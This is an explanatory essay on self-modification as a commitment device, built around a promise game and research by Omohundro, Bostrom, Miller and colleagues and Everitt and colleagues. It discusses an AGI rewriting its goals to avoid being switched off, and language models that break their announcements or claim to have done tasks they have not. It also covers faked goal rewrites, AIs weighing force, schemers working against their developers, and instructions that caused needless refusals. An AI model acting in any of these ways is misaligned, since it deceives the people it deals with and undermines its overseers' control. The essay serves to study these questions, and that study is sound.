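# Self-modification as a commitment device: can an AI make a promise binding by rewriting its own goals?

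## Why a promise needs something behind it

A commitment device is anything an agent does now that prevents it from acting otherwise later or penalizes it for doing so. Signing a contract is one, and so is putting up a house as security for a loan. Economists and political scientists study these devices because many deals that would benefit both sides fail without one. In such deals, one party has to act first, relying on the other's promise, and the other will gain by breaking that promise once the first has acted.

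Artificial agents that trade, negotiate or share work with people and each other face the same problem, and some researchers have proposed an unusual remedy. An AI might rewrite its own goals, its decision rule or its weights (the numbers inside a trained neural network that determine how it behaves) so that it will later want to keep its word, and let others see the change.

Whether self-modification could work as a commitment device depends on what makes others believe a promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or brings significant costs. It calls the commitment credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. That is a low bar, since a gullible listener may believe a promise without good reason. A stricter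 usage counts a promise as credible only when the other party has good reason to expect the promiser to keep it.

### The promise game

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) presents the problem as a two-step game between Alice and an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Alice plays Nice or Mean. The AGI is better off if she plays Nice, and it promises her a reward for doing so. The paper gives only an order of preference, so the figures in the table are invented to keep the sums easy. The AI in the version here need not be especially intelligent.

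| Alice plays | The AI then | The AI gets | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | owes her nothing | 2 | 1 |
| Nice | gives the reward | 6 | 3 |
| Nice | withholds the reward | 8 | 0 |

Each number measures how much that player values the outcome, all things considered. Alice's 3 counts for nothing in the AI's score.

Solving such a game starts with the last move. Suppose Alice has played Nice. The AI now gets 6 if it rewards her and 8 if it doesn't. It takes the 8, because she has already moved and a reward can't affect her choice. Alice can predict this, so she expects 0 from Nice and 1 from Mean, and she plays Mean. The AI ends with 2 and Alice with 1, when they could have had 6 and 3. The AI loses more than Alice (4 points against 2), even though it is the one that would have broken its promise.

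The AI's promise fails because it changes no payoff, even if Alice understands the game and the AI intends to pay when it promises. Game theorists call this cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes as costless, non-binding communication that can still inform a listener whose interests are close enough to the speaker's. In the promise game, their interests are not close enough. An AI that meant to pay and an AI that meant to cheat would both promise the reward, since both gain when Alice plays Nice, so Alice learns nothing from the promise.

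A penalty, *c*, for breaking the promise changes the AI's choice. Withholding the reward now gives the AI 8 − *c*, while giving it still yields 6, so the AI gives the reward whenever *c* is greater than 2. With a penalty of 3, it gets 6 for keeping the promise and 5 for breaking it. Alice can work that out, so she plays Nice. The penalty is never imposed, and the AI would give up almost 4 points to have it in place. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) applies the same reasoning to two cars at an intersection, where a driver could commit to destroy an amount greater than 1 if it departs from the recommended move. A penalty that is imposed only some of the time has to be larger. For example, a penalty of 4 imposed half the time averages 2, which leaves the AI indifferent between keeping and breaking the promise.

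Alice does not need to be certain that the AI will keep its promise. If she thinks it will with probability *p*, Nice is worth 3*p* to her and Mean is worth 1, so she plays Nice when *p* is at least 1/3 (assuming she gives the AI the benefit of the doubt at exactly 1/3, where the two are equal). The threshold is this low because, if the AI cheats her, she ends up only 1 point worse off than if she had played Mean. If being cheated left her at −5 instead of 0, *p* would have to be at least 3/4.

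The penalty concerns the AI's incentives and the probability concerns Alice's beliefs, so either can be high enough without the other. An AI with a penalty of 100 meets Mean even if Alice has never heard of the penalty. An AI with no penalty collects 8 if Alice trusts it at even odds. The AI therefore does best by seeming bound while remaining free, which gives Alice good reason to ask for evidence.

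Threats have the same problem as promises. In the other half of Miller and colleagues' example, the AGI threatens to punish Alice for playing Mean. Once she has played it, punishing her would use up resources and gain the AGI nothing, so she ignores the threat. Whatever makes promises binding can therefore make threats binding too, which is why *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the ability to commit "dual-use". Its example is ransomware, which works better for a hacker who can commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

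### Where the penalty can come from

Courts are the most familiar backing for a promise. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) lists legal proceedings for breach of contract among the ways to enforce joint commitments. If a court would make the AI's owner pay damages that cost the AI 3, the promise holds. But contracts leave cases out and enforcing them costs money, two weaknesses that *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites from the economic literature. A reward worth 3 to Alice may not justify a lawsuit.

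If the game repeats, concern for its reputation can give the AI a reason to keep its promise. Suppose that Alice plays Mean forever after a single broken promise. By breaking it, the AI gains 2 points once but loses 4 in every later round. If the chance of a further round is always *δ*, the expected loss is 4*δ*/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 2 when *δ* exceeds 1/3. (This equals Alice's own threshold only because of the particular payoffs.) The argument fails if both sides know which round is the last. The AI will break its promise in that round, so Alice will play Mean. Since she will do so whatever happened earlier, the AI has no reason to keep its promise in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

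Miller and colleagues add two doubts about relying on reputation. The gain from one betrayal may outweigh everything that comes later. And an AI that can rewrite itself has less reason to fear a bad reputation, because after a public betrayal it could change its goals and win trust back. Others will foresee this and give its record less weight. If so, the possibility of a rewrite weakens one of the ordinary reasons for trusting an agent, even one that has not rewritten itself.

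A promiser can also remove the tempting option altogether, which amounts to an unlimited penalty. Thomas Schelling made the classic argument that limiting one's own options can be a strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage gained through AI to trample them, calls such moves foreclosure guarantees and distinguishes them from costly signals. In the promise game, the AI could place the reward in a smart contract, a program that runs automatically when certain conditions hold, and have it pay Alice as soon as she plays Nice. The outcome worth 8 is then no longer possible. This method needs a program that can tell Nice from Mean, which is easy for a delivery of coins but much harder for a year of good-faith cooperation.

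The remaining source is a change in what the promiser prefers. Miller and colleagues suggest that the AGI "visibly change its utility function" so that going back on its word carries significant disutility. A utility function scores outcomes, and economists use it to model an agent's final goal, meaning what it values for its own sake. In the table, the AI would lower its own valuation of cheating Alice from 8 to 5. Of the four sources, only this one rewrites the AI's goals. A court, a reputation or a smart contract changes what the AI can do or what will happen to it. The main argument for the rewrite is that, by its old scoring, the AI gets 6 instead of 2.

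### How language models treat a bare promise

Experiments on language models give some idea of how artificial agents behave without any of these supports. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from six developers in six standard games, with groups of three to five players. In the Public Goods game, for instance, each player holds 5 tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.5 and split equally. The researchers told each model what it had "publicly announced" it would do and what the others had announced, then had it choose its real move in private. Under the rules, the model was to maximise its final payout, and there was no penalty for breaking an announcement. The researchers took the most common of five answers as the model's decision.

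On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Shi and colleagues also sort these departures by who gained and who lost. Models broke their word 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain came at the group's expense. The second case is the relevant comparison for the promise game, where cheating gives the AI 2 more points and Alice 3 fewer.

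Here too, the averages combine very different results. In the Public Goods game, Qwen3-30B never broke its word, while GPT-5 did so in 83% of cases, or five in six. A player who always contributes nothing would have the same rate, because it would keep its word only when it had announced zero.

The experimenters assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen to make, which is perhaps a weaker test than breaking their own. A second language model graded 20,428 of the explanations that models gave when they departed from an announcement. For most of the models, the majority of these explanations showed little or no sign that the model had registered the broken promise, though this evidence covers only what the models wrote down.

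The follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in July, let the models make their own announcements. GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 were put into groups of five to play the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move. It then saw what everyone had done, scored the others for trustworthiness and used those scores in planning the next round.

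The rate of broken announcements ranged from 0% for Claude in Weakest Link, where the group's reward depends on its laziest member, to 98.6% for Llama in El Farol, where a bar is worth visiting only if fewer than half the players go. GPT-5.2 broke its word 96.7% of the time in one game and 15.3% in another. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, agents had already described the deviation in their private plans in over 90% of cases. A high rate does not always mean harm. In the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally and each gains by ordering the expensive dish, the Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and all did better.

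Reputation should help most when a game is repeated, and in some games it did. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in each later round. GPT-5.2 broke between 90% and 100% of its announcements in all ten rounds.

The more trusting model did worse when models were mixed. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 a round to their 2.37, and among four Claude agents it earned 0.02 to their 2.62. Llama behaved as if announcements bound the speaker, ordering the cheap dish when the others announced it, while they ordered the expensive one. Like Alice, it played Nice on the strength of cheap talk. When Claude and GPT agents played each other, they became honest by the fourth round, announcing the expensive dish and then ordering it, but they did not cooperate. Shi and colleagues warn against reading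 their rates as estimates for deployed systems, and the makers of all three models have since released newer ones.

A promise can also fail because the agent misjudges who has the right to cancel it. In the scripted workplace used in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), larger models and those that reason at length dropped a promise when anyone told them directly that they could, whereas smaller models kept promises even after the person they owed had released them. The first error is worse for Alice, because a stranger could talk the AI out of giving her the reward.

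Sometimes the promised act was never possible. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, study chatbots that promise a reminder tomorrow even though they will not run again until the user writes. In the promise game, this means the row with the reward is missing from the table. Neither a penalty nor a rewrite of its goals can make an AI take an action that is unavailable to it.

The test consisted of 293 requests for later action, such as sending a reminder, calling back or remembering a fact for next time, in five set-ups. One gave the model no tools, and one gave it tools that could not act later. The other three each added one way to follow through: a scheduler, a memory, or a way to hand work to human staff. With no tools and no information about their situation, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of responses, mostly by promising things they could not do and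 otherwise by claiming to have done things they had not done. In the same condition, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, because in 81.6% of its replies it said plainly that it could not do what the user asked or told the user how to get it done, which the researchers count as a good outcome.

That comparison needs some care because GPT-6.1 Sol also judged every response, including its own. The automatic checker tended to flag too many responses compared with human labels. After correcting for its false alarms, Tang and colleagues estimated that the small models' rate was at least 31.5%.

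Even with a scheduler available, the small models made no scheduler call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, so users were promised reminders that nothing was set to deliver. For GPT-6.1 Sol the figure was 1.2%. The researchers tried three fixes on the small models. Telling a model in plain sentences what it could and could not do between messages cut failures from 45.9% to 25.0% where it had no tools, but made no difference where it had a scheduler. Firm instructions to use the tool or decline removed more failures, but also led the models to refuse reminders they could have set. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the faulty ones removed the most, with fewer needless refusals. All three fixes worked mainly by getting the models to promise less.

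## The argument for changing one's own goals in order to be trusted

Most researchers who write about advanced AI start from the opposite expectation, that an agent will guard its final goals against change. The only standard an agent has for judging a proposed change is the goal it already holds. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI that makes paperclips and considers making thumbtacks instead. It would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is probably the one it already has. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) has a starker case, in which the change would make an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible want as few as possible.

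This is usually called goal preservation. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) gave an early statement of the underlying idea in *The Basic AI Drives*, where "drives" are tendencies that an AI will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), he describes a chess robot that would resist an added interest in checkers because it would then play less chess. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, limits the argument to final goals, since any sensible agent revises its subgoals as it learns. He also suggests that, for software, keeping its goals could matter more than staying alive. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy ends, as long as something continues to pursue the goal.

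In the promise game, the AI is right to preserve its goals if Alice has already played Nice when someone proposes a rewrite. Suppose the rewrite would lower its valuation of cheating her from 8 to 5. The AI would then give the reward and get 6, when it could have cheated and got 8, so it refuses. The case for the rewrite depends on making it before she moves.

### Three statements of the exception

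Omohundro recognised from the start that an agent may sometimes have reason to change its own utility function. The transcript of his 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), lists three such cases. Two are curiosities: a utility function that refers to its own stored value, and one so large that deleting part of it frees useful memory. In the third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent adds a preference for retaliating against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating also harms the agent, and reveals the change to its opponent. An opponent who had not expected retaliation on those terms may then decide not to attack, in which case the agent never has to retaliate. Omohundro's original paper, as quoted by Miller and colleagues, adds that the opponent must believe the revelation.

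Bostrom applied the idea to promises. An agent might miss out on good deals because potential partners do not trust it to keep its side. It might therefore adopt honouring its earlier commitments as a final goal, and let others verify that it has. Agents that could do this flexibly and transparently could enforce deals among themselves. Omohundro's taste for revenge prepares an agent for one kind of encounter, whereas Bostrom's goal covers whatever the agent later promises, so one rewrite could serve for many deals.

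An agent may also accept a change because others want it to have different goals. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might take payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would rather keep only some of its original goals than be destroyed. Neither needs to make a promise, but like the AI in the promise game, each gives up part of a goal because keeping all of it would serve that goal worse.

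Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström developed the exception at greatest length. Häggström (2020) described their purpose as examining Omohundro and Bostrom's theory for an AI that has to interact with other agents. They open with a story about a paperclip AGI whose programmers are likely to turn it off. It considers promising to look after their welfare, then realises that its future self would break the promise once it no longer feared being turned off, and that the programmers would probably foresee this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires. This serves its original goal, because an AGI that gives paperclips only half the weight still makes more of them than one that has been turned off.

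### The argument, premise by premise

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an AGI would want to change its utility function. The AGI expects to do better, as measured by its old function, if it makes the change; it cares how other agents will interact with it; and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. Miller and colleagues hold that a rational AGI should make the change if and only if the first condition is met. The other two explain how changing its goals could help it achieve its old ones.

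In the promise game, the argument needs five premises:

1. The AI picks whatever it expects to score highest by its present final goal, and rewriting itself is one of its options.
2. Alice's move matters to the AI.
3. Alice decides by predicting what the AI will do next, and she can see enough of its goal for a change there to alter her prediction.
4. Once rewritten, the AI acts on its new goal.
5. The gain from Alice's better move exceeds whatever the rewrite costs, measured by the old goal.

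Without a rewrite, Alice plays Mean and the AI gets 2. If the AI first lowers its valuation of cheating to 5, Alice sees that it now prefers to pay, so she plays Nice, it pays, and it gets 6. This outcome is also worth 6 under the AI's original goals, because the rewrite changed only the value of cheating. The AI would make the change as long as the computing time and any later loss from having changed total less than the 4 points it gains.

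Rewriting its goals can benefit the AI even if Alice might not see the change. Suppose Alice plays Nice only if she sees the new goal, which happens with probability *s*. The rewrite is then worth 6*s* + 2(1 − *s*), or 2 + 4*s*, to the old AI, compared with 2 for staying as it is. If *s* is one half, the gain is 2 points. This assumes that Alice never thinks she sees a rewrite that hasn't happened. If she could make that mistake, the AI would rather fake a rewrite and get 8.

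Keeping its old goal and behaving like the rewritten AI would not normally be enough to get the AI 6, because Alice moves before it acts. She has only its goal to go on, and she can see that its goal favours cheating her, so the AI has to change the goal before she decides if it is to affect her choice. Bostrom mentions a case where acting as if the goal had changed does work. An agent that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose might adopt an altruistic goal towards them, but it could do as well by acting at each moment as if it had that goal, because its actions supply the evidence. An agent that could be relied on to carry out a plan it would later prefer to drop would not need the rewrite either, though decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent can do that.

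### When an agent leaves its goal alone

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares) described the arguments for AI drives as intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gave a mathematical model of goal preservation. At each step, the agent acts on the world, chooses the policy or utility function it will have at the next step, and then receives an observation. It aims to maximise a sum of utilities, each between 0 and 1, weighting utility *k* steps ahead by *γ*^*k*, with *γ* between 0 and 1. The model lets the agent make essentially any change to itself at any time, which deliberately overstates what a real system could do.

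Whether such an agent leaves its goal alone depends on how it values the future.

| Type of agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to choose its later actions | What it does about self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either its present or its future one | Adopts a goal that everything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Is indifferent, so may damage itself |
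| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have by then | Makes only harmless changes |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that earns reward by winning and finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 forever. The hedonistic agent exploits the bug because a permanent utility of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − *γ*), the largest total possible. The realistic agent foresees that exploiting the bug would leave its future self with no reason to win. It judges that future by its current goal of winning, so it leaves the bug alone.

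Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will do equally well by that function in the situations the agent actually reaches. The proof compares adopting a new policy with keeping the old one. If the new policy would do worse after some observation, adopting it lowers the expected total utility, so the agent does not adopt it. The comparison works only if both choices lead to the same observations with the same probabilities. This holds under their assumption that the agent's observations may depend on what it does in the world, but not on how it has changed itself. They call this mainly a technical assumption, and a reasonable one if the agent's internals have some integrity.

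From the AI's side, Alice's move is an observation. In the promise game, she plays Nice if she sees a rewrite and Mean if she doesn't, so a visible rewrite raises the probability of observing Nice from 0 to 1. This violates the theorem's assumption, so the theorem no longer applies. The realistic way of valuing the future then favours the rewrite by 6 to 2, ignoring discounting. The theorem and the exception are compatible. In both, the agent judges by its present goal and foresees how a changed self would act, but only in the exception can someone outside see the change and respond to it. An AI whose goals nobody can read fits the model of Everitt and colleagues, and the argument for rewriting gives it no reason to change its goals.

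*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* raises a more basic challenge by denying that rational agents must preserve their goals at all. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take the means to its goal, because the abandoned goal is no longer its own. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue over two days but will lose that goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. The critic argued that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall blue and is choosing something that will prevent it.

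The critic seems right about agents that score the whole future by their present goal, which is how the realistic agent works. The reply in the discussion was that such agents may well exist, but that instrumental rationality alone does not require an agent to be one. If the timing argument is sound, the AI needs less persuading to rewrite itself, but Alice also has less reason to expect it to keep its new goal, because the tendency to preserve goals that discourages the rewrite also helps to protect the new goal afterwards.

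### Reputation, suspicion and strength

An AI with a reputation to protect may not need to rewrite its goals. When the promise game repeats and the chance of another round is above 1/3, the AI already earns 6 a round by keeping its promises for fear of losing Alice's trust, so a rewrite adds nothing. The argument for rewriting is strongest for one-off deals and relationships likely to end soon. Rewriting also helps when both sides know which round is last. A rewritten AI would keep its promise in the final round because it prefers to, so Alice would have no reason to expect cheating there, and cooperation would not unravel backward from that round.

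Miller and colleagues partly answer the objection by pointing out that a rewrite could repair a bad reputation. But this also depends on how well others can observe the rewrite. If nobody can see it, a disgraced AI can't use it to win back trust, and its reputation constrains it as before. If everyone can see rewrites clearly, the AI's record hardly matters, since others can inspect its goals directly. The problem arises in between, when a rewrite is visible enough to win back some trust but not reliable enough to deserve it. The AI could then cheat, appear to reform, and cheat again.

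The power to rewrite one's own goals may also harm agents that would have kept their word anyway. Miller and colleagues compare it to a spell that compels you to tell the truth but has some drawback. You could cast it before a first date, a criminal trial or a business negotiation. Once everyone knows about the spell, anyone who declines to cast it looks dishonest. Similarly, an AI that could visibly make itself hate lying, but doesn't, would give others a reason to distrust it.

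This result is possible in the promise game, but it isn't inevitable. Suppose half of all AIs are honest, meaning they would pay Alice without any rewrite, and she can't tell them from the others. Her threshold is 1/3, so she plays Nice with all of them. Now suppose AIs can visibly rewrite themselves, but lose 1 point if they do. If Alice goes on trusting AIs that haven't rewritten themselves, none of them will. If she starts to treat those AIs as cheats, every AI rewrites itself to get 5 instead of 2, and the honest ones lose a point to keep the trust they already had. Both patterns are stable. If only a fifth of AIs had been honest, Alice would have played Mean with everyone before rewrites were possible, and the honest ones would have gained by rewriting themselves. So whether the option to rewrite hurts honest AIs depends on how much Alice trusted them before they had it.

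Miller and colleagues accept that an AI far stronger than everyone around it has the least reason to rewrite its goals. They expect that an AGI that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe would probably keep its utility function, because it would no longer need anyone's cooperation. They add that an AGI dominant on Earth might still expect to meet equals elsewhere one day, and might treat life on Earth well as a signal to them. This protection is weak because it depends on the AGI giving weight to a meeting that may never happen and thinking that the strangers will learn how it behaved.

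The case is different for an AI that might win a conflict but can't count on it. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that such an AI has less motive for conflict and more for cooperation, and that its choice depends on their relative expected utility. As a rough illustration in the promise game, suppose taking what it wants by force is worth 8 to the AI and defeat is worth 0. An AI that can't make a credible promise gets 2 from dealing with Alice, so it prefers force once its chance of winning exceeds 1/4. An AI that can rewrite itself visibly gets 6, so it prefers force only above 3/4. If the chance of winning is between 1/4 and 3/4, the ability to rewrite itself leads the AI to make a deal instead of fighting. Above 3/4, the AI prefers force either way, and this is when Alice would most want to rely on its promises.

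### Whether intelligence would then shape goals

Miller and colleagues draw a broader conclusion about the orthogonality thesis, which in Bostrom's formulation holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. They distinguish a strong thesis, that this holds in any given environment, from a weak thesis, that for more or less any pairing of goal and intelligence, some environment exists in which the two are compatible. They claim counterexamples only to the strong thesis, and the published version of their paper has a correspondingly narrower title, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*.

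Miller and colleagues reason that a more intelligent AGI will probably understand game theory better and so recognise more rewrites that would improve how others treat it. Its goals would then depend partly on its intelligence. Their strongest version of the argument concerns a world where many AGIs with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive. Falling slightly behind is fatal, and the AGIs do not coordinate to limit the competition. Each AGI gives a fraction *p* of its utility function's weight to influencing others and the rest to its original goal. If a higher *p* brings more resources, any AGI that keeps *p* lower than its rivals do dies, and *p* approaches 1 among the survivors. AGIs that began with very different goals might end up with nearly the same one.

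The strong thesis, as they define it, does fail if such a world is possible, but it is less clear that anyone held it. Bostrom's thesis is about which minds could exist, and he had already noted that minds able to modify themselves may not stay as they are. His example is an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not remain intelligent for long. A highly intelligent mind that loves paperclips can exist even if it would soon decide to love something else as well.

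Whether an AI would rewrite its goals also seems to depend less on its intelligence than on its need for others. A brilliant AI that depends on nobody would leave its goals alone, while a much less intelligent one might accept a rewrite that its programmers explained to it. More intelligence could even make a real rewrite less likely, because the AI would be better at faking one. At any level of intelligence, an AI in the promise game that valued keeping its current goals at more than 4 points would be right to refuse the rewrite. It might not survive the harshest competition, but in milder conditions, where being trusted is useful but not essential, it would survive with less.

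In less extreme cases, the original goal also keeps a good deal of influence, because it determines which rewrites are worth making. A paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker could both come to value keeping their promises and still want different things from every deal. Their goals would share one part, which is a much weaker claim than convergence on a single goal.

Miller and colleagues end their published abstract by saying that nothing in the analysis "weakens arguments concerning the risks of AGI". This fits their account of power, in which an AGI strong enough to ignore everyone else would have little reason to change its goals for their sake.

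## What would be rewritten: a goal, a rule or trained weights

So far, the AI has rewritten itself by changing one number in a table, its score for cheating Alice. It could also bind itself without changing that score. An AI built on a neural network has no such table, so any of these changes is harder to make than to describe.

### Four changes to the same AI

An AI that wants Alice to believe its promise could penalise itself for breaking that promise, come to value promise-keeping in general, fix a rule of action while leaving its goals alone, or remove its own ability to cheat. In the promise game, any of these four changes would make it give the reward. If Alice can see the change, she plays Nice and the AI gets 6. As the table shows, the four differ in what the AI does if cheating Alice later becomes worth 10 by its old scoring, and in whether they cover its next promise.

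| Change | Its score for cheating Alice | If cheating becomes worth 10 | Its next promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 3 for breaking this promise | 5 | Cheats (7 against 6) | Not covered |
| Penalty of 3 for breaking any promise | 5 | Cheats (7 against 6) | Covered |
| Fixed rule: give the reward if Alice plays Nice | 8 | Gives the reward | Not covered |
| No ability to withhold the reward | 8, but out of reach | Gives the reward | Covered only if cheating would take the same ability |

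A penalty keeps the AI to its promise only if it is larger than the temptation to break it. It also gives the AI a reason to look for a way out. If Alice released it from the promise, it could withhold the reward and get 8 with no penalty, so it would gain 2 points by persuading or frightening her into releasing it. The wording of the penalty would have to allow for this, and for an AI that pays late or pays in something worthless.

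An AI that values keeping promises in general doesn't have to rewrite itself for each new deal. If it gained 3 points for every promise it kept, instead of losing 3 for every promise it broke, it would still pay Alice (9 against 8). But it would also gain by promising to do things it was going to do anyway, and might fill its time with pointless promises. A penalty avoids this, but makes the AI wary of promises it might break by accident. Either version also makes the AI more likely to keep promises that nobody else wants it to keep, such as a vow to punish Alice.

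An AI with a desire to keep its promises would also need a rule about who has the right to cancel them and a record of which are still in force. In the tests in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, nearly all the models obeyed a bystander who reinstated a promise after the person they owed had cancelled it. Giving the models a rule about who has the right to cancel fixed some of their errors. Fixing other errors required a record of each promise's status, which an agent can keep for itself.

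A fixed rule holds however much the AI would gain by breaking it, but the AI still has to apply it. If the AI uses its old goal to decide whether Alice's move counts as Nice, it gains 2 points whenever it finds that she fell short. Her move is plain to see in the game, but it wouldn't be in a year of joint work. In situations the rule doesn't cover, the AI still acts on its old goal.

Removing a capability binds the AI regardless of its goals or reasoning. It suits a promise not to do something. For example, the AI could back a promise not to break into Alice's computers by losing the skill to do so, though it might still be able to hire someone who has that skill. It suits the promise game badly, because there the AI cheats by doing nothing, and no agent can remove its own ability to do nothing. The AI could at most lose the ability to stop a payment already under way, but then it couldn't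 stop a payment to a fraudster either.

### Drawing threats onto something harmless

A surrogate goal is a much smaller addition, meant to make threats less damaging. Baumann proposed the idea in 2017, and Oesterheld and Conitzer developed it formally in 2022. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, illustrate it with an AI agent that makes business decisions for its owner. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless the owner leaves the local market. The owner makes the agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertising. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way at the same cost to herself.

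The owner gains when the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat. If the agent refuses 40% of the time and Alice always follows through, the owner would suffer the adverts 40% of the time without the surrogate goal. With it, Alice burns her money in those cases and the owner loses nothing. Alice is no worse off, unlike when an agent commits never to give in. But she has to believe that the agent really cares about burnt money, and she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since both work equally well on the agent. The owner could give her a reason by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the harmful threat. But if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal and threatened the adverts anyway, the owner would suffer them more often.

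Oesterheld and colleagues tested the idea on language models, using 101 scenarios that each contained an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. A model succeeded if it gave in to both equally often. Simply instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, worked well on GPT-3.5. So did a program that called the model three times, first to detect a money-burning threat, then to translate it into the ordinary one, and finally to answer the translation as if it were the original.

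They also measured side effects in 1,216 situations in which the agent could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat, such as an art installation that burns banknotes. Ideally, the surrogate goal would change nothing there. The three-call program changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, and fine-tuning by about 9%. These are old models, but the result makes sense because the program passes the question to an unchanged model when it detects no threat, whereas a fine-tuned model uses its altered weights in every conversation.

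The program is a rule of action that served the same purpose as a goal. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) generalizes this to games in which players submit programs to act for them. If the programs would otherwise reach a wasteful outcome, they switch to one that leaves every player at least as well off. The players' payoff functions stay the same.

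Only the agent cares about burnt money, and its owner's goals do not change. Surrogate goals are therefore close to an older idea in economics called strategic delegation. Vickers (1985) and Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied firms whose owners hire managers and choose how to pay them. An owner whose goal remains profit can earn more by paying the manager partly for sales. The manager then produces more than a pure profit-seeker would, and a rival who knows about the contract cuts its own output. If both owners do this, both can end up with less profit.

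In the promise game, the AI could likewise hand the decision about the reward to a separate program that scores cheating at 5. Alice would play Nice, the program would give her the reward, and the AI would get 6. But the AI would still score cheating at 8, so once Alice had moved, the AI would gain 2 points by replacing the program. Alice would therefore need to know that it couldn't. If the AI rewrote its own goal instead, no separate principal would still hold the old one, unless somebody owned the AI.

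### Why a trained network has no entry for its goal

Early writers on AI safety often imagined agents whose goals were stored in a compact form, such as a utility function that another agent could read or even merge with its own. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* contrasts this with the systems developers build, which may be as messy and opaque as human brains. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights and adds up the results in many layers, and then gives a probability for each possible next word. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's output with the output the developers want and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the difference.

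Nobody enters a goal into an AI during training, and no single weight holds one. When people talk about a model's goal, they are summarising how it behaves across many situations. A trained AI therefore has no score for cheating Alice that it could lower from 8 to 5. It would have to change its weights until it behaved as if the score were 5, and nobody knows in advance exactly which weights to change. A very capable AI might one day rebuild itself so that its goals are stored in one place, perhaps to win others' trust, but that would be a far larger change than the promise requires.

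Developers usually change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning. LoRA, a common version that needs less computation, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) is probably the closest existing attempt to write a utility function into a model by fine-tuning. The researchers wrote down two utility functions, one purely self-interested and one with a moral term weighted at 0.5. They worked out what each would recommend in a set of situations and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the answers, so the model learned only from examples of each function's recommendations. The two agents behaved distinctly and mostly in line with their stated beliefs, but both sometimes chose actions that didn't fit those beliefs. This matters for Alice because an AI that behaves almost as if it scored cheating at 5 may still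 cheat her.

A developer could also train an AI to know about a promise it has made. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers paying an AI that secretly works against its developers to help them instead. Because the AI makes the deal in one conversation and then works in thousands of others, the developers would train it on documents about the negotiation, some of which the AI would write. Redwood Research regards this as probably the best method in practice, but warns that an AI might fail to convince itself in other conversations that it had made a deal. The training gives the AI a belief about what it has agreed to but could leave its goals unchanged, in which case it would have to keep the deal for the sake of the payment.

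Editing the weights directly would be more precise if it worked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried three such edits on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model, to remove a tendency towards harmful answers that earlier fine-tuning had caused. None of them removed it. In one case, about 97% of the internal structure that carried the tendency re-formed in the part that the edit had cleared. The study tested only one model, and its edits were meant to remove a tendency, whereas a promise would usually require adding one. Still, the results give an AI no reason to expect that it could find and change its goal with a single edit.

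### When narrow training spreads

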